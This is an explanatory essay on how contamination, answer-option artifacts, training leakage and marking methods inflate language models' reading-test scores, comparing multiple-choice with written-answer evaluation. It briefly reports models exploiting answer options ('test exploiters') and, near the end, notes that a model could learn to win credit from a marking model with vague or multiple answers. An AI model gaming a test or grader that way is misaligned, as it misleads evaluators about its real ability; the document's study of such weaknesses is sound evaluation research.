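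How much the remaining shortcuts inflate a zero-shot score depends on the score. Using the earlier formula for reading and guessing, suppose a model can correctly guess the answers to half of the questions without the passage. If it scores 70%, it read successfully on only 40% of the questions, whereas assuming blind guessing would give 60%. If it scores 92%, the two figures are 84% and 89%. So disagreement over artifacts matters a lot for middling scores but little for the best ones.

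### Questions the model has already seen

None of these calculations allows for contamination, which is a risk for both RACE and ReClor because their questions came from public sources.

BenchMarker looks for contamination by searching the web for each question together with its right answer. A language model then checks whether any result contains the item exactly or almost exactly. Pages that contain only the relevant fact don't count. This method found that 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, appear online.

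The method misses many questions that are online. On 229 questions that annotators had looked up by hand in four search engines, the best version agreed with them 71% of the time. When it flagged a question, it was right 86% of the time, but its published scores imply that it found only about 56% of the questions the annotators found. The search service it relies on returns only part of what the public search page does. A flag is therefore fairly good evidence that a question is online, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that it isn't. Even when a question is online, a developer may not have trained on the page.

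Balepur and colleagues found that models tend to score higher on the contaminated part of a benchmark than on the rest. Memorization is the obvious explanation, but widely copied questions may also be easier or be about better-known facts.

A rough calculation shows how much memory it would take to explain a high reading score. If a model has memorised a share $m$ of the answers and would score $s$ on the others, its total is

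$$m + (1-m)s$$

GPT-4o scored 92.3% on RACE's high-school questions. If it would have scored 85% without memorising any answers, it would need to have memorised $(92.3-85)/(100-85)$, or 49%, of them to reach 92.3%. If it would have scored 90%, it would need to have memorised 23%. Those are large shares, but a model trained on the RACE test file could have memorised that many.

Chizhov and colleagues argue that memorisation doesn't explain their HellaSwag results, because the models often chose the same wrong answer with and without the context, whereas a memorised answer would be correct. They also measured how close each question was to its nearest neighbour in HellaSwag's training set, and found no significant link between closeness and choosing the same answer both times. The repeated errors are the stronger evidence, because closeness to the training set doesn't show whether a model saw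 the validation questions themselves. Chizhov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out contamination in models whose developers keep the training data secret.

### Reading tests inside instruction tuning

A model can also train on a reading test without anyone intending to cheat, for example during instruction tuning, the further training on questions and instructions that usually follows pretraining. Several public instruction-tuning collections contain multiple-choice reading sets.

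| Public collection or model | Some of the sets it trains on |
|---|---|
| UnifiedQA (2020) | RACE and seven other question sets |
| P3 prompts, used for T0 (2021) | DREAM, COSMOS QA |
| P3 prompts, used for T0+ (2021) | The same, plus RACE and HellaSwag |
| Google's first FLAN collection (2021) | COSMOS QA, HellaSwag |

FlanV2, the 2023 successor to FLAN, combines FLAN with P3 and other collections. It also includes e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. A model tuned on all of FlanV2 is therefore trained on labels from SNLI, whose artifacts Gururangan and colleagues described in 2018.

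A model tuned on RACE isn't zero-shot on RACE, but it's less clear whether a model trained on DREAM is. Both datasets consist of English exam questions, so the model has had practice with the format. Training on RACE++ didn't help the options-only classifier on COSMOS QA, but question writers' habits may transfer better between two sets of exams.

A model can also pick up clues in pretraining. Right options tend to concern subjects that are common in Wikipedia, and a model can learn which subjects are common from ordinary text, so developers can't remove this clue by leaving tests out of instruction tuning. Zotos and colleagues also found that how common a subject is in a text collection doesn't reliably match how recognisable it is to people, so a model may have a clue that human test-takers lack.

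### Patterns that post-training can add

Post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes instruction tuning, can teach a model regularities that its developers never noticed. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between a sentence's grammatical form and its topic. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples about countries, film genres, occupations and similar facts, always using the same sentence pattern for each kind of fact. They then tested the models with the patterns swapped, for example by asking about a country in the pattern used for genres.

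The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the grammatical pattern matched the subject and 40% when it didn't. It scored 93% when the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, so it was responding more to the form of the sentence than to its meaning. Neither larger models nor earlier instruction tuning removed the effect. But the models scored 28% or less on random words arranged in the right grammatical pattern.

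The effect varied across existing models. For a sentiment task from FlanV2, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% on prompts with synonyms in the usual sentence pattern and 48% when the pattern came from another task. Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model from Meta, scored 33% both times on that task and lost only three points on e-SNLI. The sentence patterns in Shaib and colleagues' dataset were also much more rigid than those in ordinary training data, so the 54-point drop is better evidence that a large effect is possible than that it is typical.

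The training method matters too. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted false clues in the training data for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one version of a task that required answering questions about a passage, the good answers always contained a date, although the date had nothing to do with being right. The clue affected either 10% or 90% of the examples.

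The researchers compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour a better answer over a worse one, and KTO trains it on answers marked good or bad. On most of the passage tasks, supervised fine-tuning scored between about 40% and 48%, while DPO and KTO scored between 30% and 34%. On arithmetic problems, DPO and KTO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning. Raising the share of affected examples from 10% to 90% often, but not always, lowered accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply when the good answers to passage questions were all "no answer".

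Shuieh and colleagues suggest that learning a whole good answer makes a model attend to the passage, while comparing answers makes it attend to whatever distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Their scores can't be used to measure the full harm from the clues, because even the milder condition contained them. But the scores show that a model can carry shortcuts from post-training into a zero-shot test.

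### An order for the checks

The following checks can be used to judge a reported zero-shot reading score. Those that need only documents or an unmodified model come early. The contamination check comes before the partial prompts because a model that remembers the answers may do well on partial prompts by recalling them.

1. **Read the prompt and the training record.** The score isn't zero-shot if the prompt contains solved examples, or if the developer lists the test or a collection that includes it. If the developer publishes nothing about the training data, the question stays open.
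2. **Use questions the model can't have seen.** These can be exams from after the training data ends, like the LSAT that Ku used, or unpublished ones, like the two university exam sets that Zotos and colleagues used. Someone should check that the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, or a drop in the score could mean either thing.
3. **Remove the passage, then the question as well.** The model, scoring method and questions should stay the same. It helps to try several wordings, because the prompt affects how willing a model is to guess. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger switched to a more standard prompt, options-only scores fell slightly, mostly because the models declined to answer. Counting a refusal as a blind guess, worth 0.25, avoids mistaking reluctance for a clean test.
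4. **Look at the questions the model still gets right.** If it names the odd one out or the only grammatical option, the writer can fix the options. If it recalls the answer from general knowledge, the passage or the question has to change.
5. **Take away the right option.** Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including questions from RACE. In a quarter of the four-option questions, they replaced the right option with a statement that no other option was correct. In the rest, they replaced a wrong one. This reduced the advantage that reasoning models got from seeing the options, while making the options harder didn't reliably do so. In a similar test by Chizhov and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B chose "none of the above" on only 6% of the HellaSwag questions it had previously got right. On the others it settled for a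 wrong ending.
6. **Change the passage so that a different option becomes right.** Srikanth and Rudinger did this with inference pairs. For the Mina item, the sentence about her sister could name Sue, and a model that used the passage would change its answer. This check takes the most work, since someone has to edit each passage and confirm the new answer.

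## Asking for a written answer instead of a choice

Swapping or rewording the options still leaves a model something to choose from. A more direct remedy is to show it only the passage and the question, and mark the answer it writes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a different task. A model writing its own answer has to produce one of what may be many correct answers, while a model given options only has to tell one correct answer from a few wrong ones.

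Without options, a model can't rule out David, prefer the longest option, or get one question in four right by guessing. Anything a fine-tuned classifier has learned about RACE's distractors also becomes useless.

Shortcuts that don't depend on the options still work when a model has to write its answer. In the Mina item, it can still search the passage for "sister" and copy the name beside it. It can also use general knowledge to answer the question about who thought of using stamps, or write "Emma" from memory if it trained on the exam. Running the written test again without the passages measures how much general knowledge and memorized answers contribute. The result is easier to interpret than a no-passage score on multiple choice, because blind guesses almost never produce the right words.

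### Questions that can stand alone

Many exam questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", make no sense without their options. Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (*Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, 2024) had GPT-4 sort the questions of nine datasets, including RACE, into those that a reader could answer without options and those that depend on them. They checked 100 questions from each group by hand and found that about 5% of the accepted questions were unsuitable, while about 40% of the rejected ones were suitable. They therefore had the model rate the suitability of each rejected question from 1 to 10 and restored those that scored at least 5. This left 3,520 of RACE's 4,934 test questions, or 71%.

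Raman and colleagues reused this collection and found the filter too lenient. They also removed questions that refer to the options indirectly, such as "What can be concluded from the passage", and questions that don't end in a period or a question mark. The punctuation rule would remove the Mina item because it ends in a gap, even though it could easily be rewritten as "What is the name of Mina's sister?"

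Rewriting can save other questions too. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) deleted options like "answers C and D are correct", marked C and D as correct, and let the model select more than one option. The model still sees the remaining options, but it can no longer get the point by favouring a combined one.

### Three ways to mark one answer

For the RACE question about why Alice handed the letter back to the mailman, the reference answer is now the correct option, that she already knew what the letter contained. The table shows how three marking methods would treat some answers a model might write.

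| Written answer | Exact match | Human judge | Another model, given the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She already knew what the letter contained | Right | Right | Right |
| She had learned the news from signs on the envelope | Wrong | Right | Probably right |
| She couldn't afford the postage | Wrong | Wrong | Probably wrong |
| She had no money and already knew the news | Wrong | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

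Exact match compares the two texts character by character, usually after a program has converted them to lowercase and removed punctuation. It works for "Emma" but fails for almost any answer that is a whole clause. A human judge recognises the second answer as the same reason in different words. To grade the last answer, the judge needs a rule for answers that are partly right and partly wrong.

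Chandak and colleagues use the term *answer matching* for having a model mark an answer against the reference. Myrzakhan and colleagues instruct the marking model to accept extra information as long as nothing in the answer conflicts with the reference. Under that rule the last answer should fail, because having no money was Alice's excuse, not her reason. But their marking model is given only the question, the reference and the written answer. These don't show that the money was an excuse, or that the envelope had signs on it, so on a reading test the marking model should probably get the passage as well.

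### How well a model marks

Raw agreement between two markers can be misleading. If people accept 70% of a model's answers and a lazy marker accepts everything, the two agree 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's $\pi$, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

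$P_o$ is the share of answers on which the markers agree, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares that the two markers accept. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The lazy marker gets −0.18.

The first test used hard competition problems from the MATH dataset, where a program can reliably check written answers. The table shows how well other ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, agreed with that program.

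| Way of scoring | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option that the model finds most probable after the question | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Asking about each option separately whether it is right | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 marks the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters marks it with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 marks it with the reference | 0.98 |

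In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice result differed from the program's, the model picked the right option but couldn't write the answer itself. Some of these differences probably have nothing to do with format, since a model that attempts the same problem twice may succeed only once.

To check how well models mark answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers marked about 800 written answers by hand on each of two tests: MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only the questions that both judged to be specific and to have a single answer. On these, the best marking models agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and a 4-billion-parameter model came close. Strong models that marked without the reference answer were too generous, and more than 80% of their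 errors came from accepting wrong answers.

These results are good evidence that models can match an answer to a reference, but not that the reference is right, because the human markers worked from it too. An error in RACE's key would therefore carry over into a written test. Academic questions with one specific answer are also easier to mark than questions about a character's motives. Myrzakhan and colleagues ran the closest check for reading tests, comparing GPT-4's marking with their own on 100 random answers from their collection. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.83, and the error rate was below 5%.

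A marking error rate of 5% can still matter. If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the marker misjudges 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, the measured score is $0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05$, or 86%. A model that answers 50% correctly would still score 50%. Marking errors therefore lower the scores of the best models most, and they can hide differences of a few points, which claims about surpassing humans often depend on.

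### How far scores fall

Myrzakhan and colleagues gave five models the 3,520 RACE questions in both formats, without solved examples. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows what each model would score on multiple choice if it got right only the questions it could answer in writing and guessed at random on the rest.

| Model | With options | Written answer | Written answer plus blind guessing |
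|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.0% | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 67.1% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 70.2% | 77.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 87.7% | 61.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8% | 60.1% | 70.1% |

The models score 20 to 27 points lower when they have to write an answer, and blind guessing explains less than half of that gap. To get from 67% to 92%, GPT-4 would have to pick the right option on about three quarters of the questions it couldn't answer in writing. Options can help that much if they remind the model of the answer or let it rule out the wrong ones.

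But the written scores are probably too low. Raman and colleagues found questions in this collection that depend on their options, and a question like "What is the best title for the passage?" has many good answers that don't match the reference. The same problem cut GPT-4's score on HellaSwag from 91% to 24%, because a story can continue in many sensible ways, and Myrzakhan and colleagues left HellaSwag out of their overall ranking. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the drop on RACE may be different now.

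More recent comparisons find a gap between multiple-choice and written scores on most tests, but its size varies a lot. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about one day's BBC stories, which the chatbots had to find by searching the web. Across 850 paired answers, they scored 86.9% when given five options and between 70.2% and 71.1% when they had to write their answers, depending on which of three models did the marking. Blind guessing would account for about 6 points of the roughly 16-point gap. The strongest models lost the least, with Gemini 3 Pro dropping 11 points and GPT-4o mini dropping 22.

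*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that models scored 12 to 39 points lower when they had to calculate an answer instead of choosing one. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the gap was 9.2 points on MMLU's academic questions, but there was no significant difference on factual questions about AI.

### When the marker makes the gap

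A large gap between multiple-choice and written-answer scores may come mostly from how the written answers are marked. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on questions about videos. Two models rated each written answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as right if it got at least 80. Separately, another model matched each written answer to the nearest option. Three of their six tests show the range of results.

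| Video test | With options | Written, marked by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written, marked by GPT-5.4 mini | Written, then matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |

On EgoSchema, the model seems to lose more than 50 points when it has to write an answer instead of choosing one. Yet for at least 44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 mini rejected an answer that was closer to the right option than to any distractor. Some of those answers were presumably vague, and a vague answer can pass matching because it only has to be closer to the right option than to the distractors. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, but we can't tell where from these scores alone.

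The choice of marking model matters less when answers are short facts. Suzgun and colleagues asked for places, dates and numbers, and all three of their marking models agreed on 94.7% of the answers. In Piercy and colleagues' study, switching the marking model changed a score by up to 11.9 points. Some RACE questions ask for names and others for explanations, so a written version would need the marking checked separately for each.

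### When the model sees the options

Raman and colleagues also had models reason about the question before seeing the options. When non-reasoning models did this and then had to name a letter immediately, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their written performance. But models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason with the options in view than when they wrote an answer without them. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options, so it can't have gained that much.

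This experiment is weaker evidence about reading than its size suggests. A program marked the written answers, so the comparison covers only questions with answers a program can check, which tend to be numbers and formulas. The program also marked an answer wrong if it gave more digits than were correct, which may have widened the gap.

Piercy and colleagues found that delaying the options made much less difference. Their AI agents searched a video without the options and saw them only for the final answer. In all 18 combinations of agent and test, the score came within 3.4 points of the score with options from the start. The agents could still compare the options against everything they had found, whereas Raman and colleagues allowed their non-reasoning models no further thought. The results fit together if most of the advantage comes from thinking about the options, whenever that happens.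 Hiding the options during reading therefore doesn't make a multiple-choice score equivalent to a written-answer score.

### What a written test gives up

Filtering shortens a test and changes what it covers. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics, with far fewer on law, history and psychology. On a reading test, filtering is most likely to remove questions about a passage's main idea or what a reader can infer from it. The remaining questions would more often ask for a detail, which a model can sometimes find by matching words.

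Reference answers are another weak point. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests models' knowledge of Kiswahili and English with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Its three marking models all agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili answers and 92.1% of the English ones. But the instructions forbade synonyms, so a correct answer failed if it wasn't listed. The researchers noticed this when many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym. Looking for "wrong" answers that several models share is an easy way to find gaps in an answer key.

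The human scores on RACE can't be compared directly with a model's written-answer scores, because all those readers chose among options. A model's 67% in writing doesn't show that it is worse than the crowd workers, who scored 73.3% with options, since people find writing harder too. In *NovelQA* (2024), readers answered 100 questions about five novels and scored 90% in writing, then 97% with options, though having already seen the questions may have helped them the second time. GPT-4's scores in the two formats differed by about 25 points. If this pattern holds more generally, removing the options would widen people's lead over models of that generation.

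*KCSAT-ML* (2026) has the same mismatch. It turns a Korean university entrance exam in mathematics into short-answer questions but takes its human error rates from the original, which was partly multiple choice. To check whether this distorted the results, the researchers separately tested the questions that had always been short-answer and found the same pattern of difficulty for models. RACE has no such questions, so a fair comparison would need new human answers, written under the same conditions and marked by the same method.

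### The case for keeping the options

Options make marking exact and tell a test-taker how specific an answer must be. Suzgun and colleagues kept multiple choice for their main results because it can be scored precisely, and their six chatbots ranked in the same order when they wrote their answers. Chandak and colleagues found that several rankings changed, but they compared 17 models, many with similar scores. On RACE, Mistral Large moved from third to first among the five models in the table. Written answers may be needed to choose between similar models, but not to separate strong models from weak ones.

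Options can also lead a model to miss a question it can answer in writing. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, models were right only in multiple choice for 19% of question-model pairs and only in writing for 6%. On one question, all five models could describe the right answer, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when given options.

Adding options is an obvious way to make guessing less effective. If the new distractors are as tempting as the old ones, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly by reading them and guesses blindly on the rest scores 70% with four options and 64% with ten. MMLU-Pro extended MMLU from four options to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the new ones. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the options alone, and it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. That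 is 19% of the way from chance to a perfect score on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro.

Raman and colleagues report that prompted models without this training mostly found MMLU-Pro harder to exploit than MMLU. The extra distractors seem to contain patterns that a model has to learn from the answer key, so they weaken a test of fine-tuned models more than a zero-shot test. Beyond some point, extra options may also make little difference. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found no significant change for GPT-4o or the Llama models on school arithmetic problems when the number of options rose from 5 to 11, though a model that can calculate the answer has little use for the distractors.

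Carefully written distractors, like those in OneStopQA, lower the guessing rate while keeping exact marking and human scores. Chandak and colleagues argue for written answers but still suggest reporting a multiple-choice score as well, because a model could learn to get credit from the marking model with vague answers or several answers at once. For an existing test like RACE, delaying the options is a compromise that keeps every question. Zou and colleagues did something similar with university students, who saw the options only after they had finished reading.
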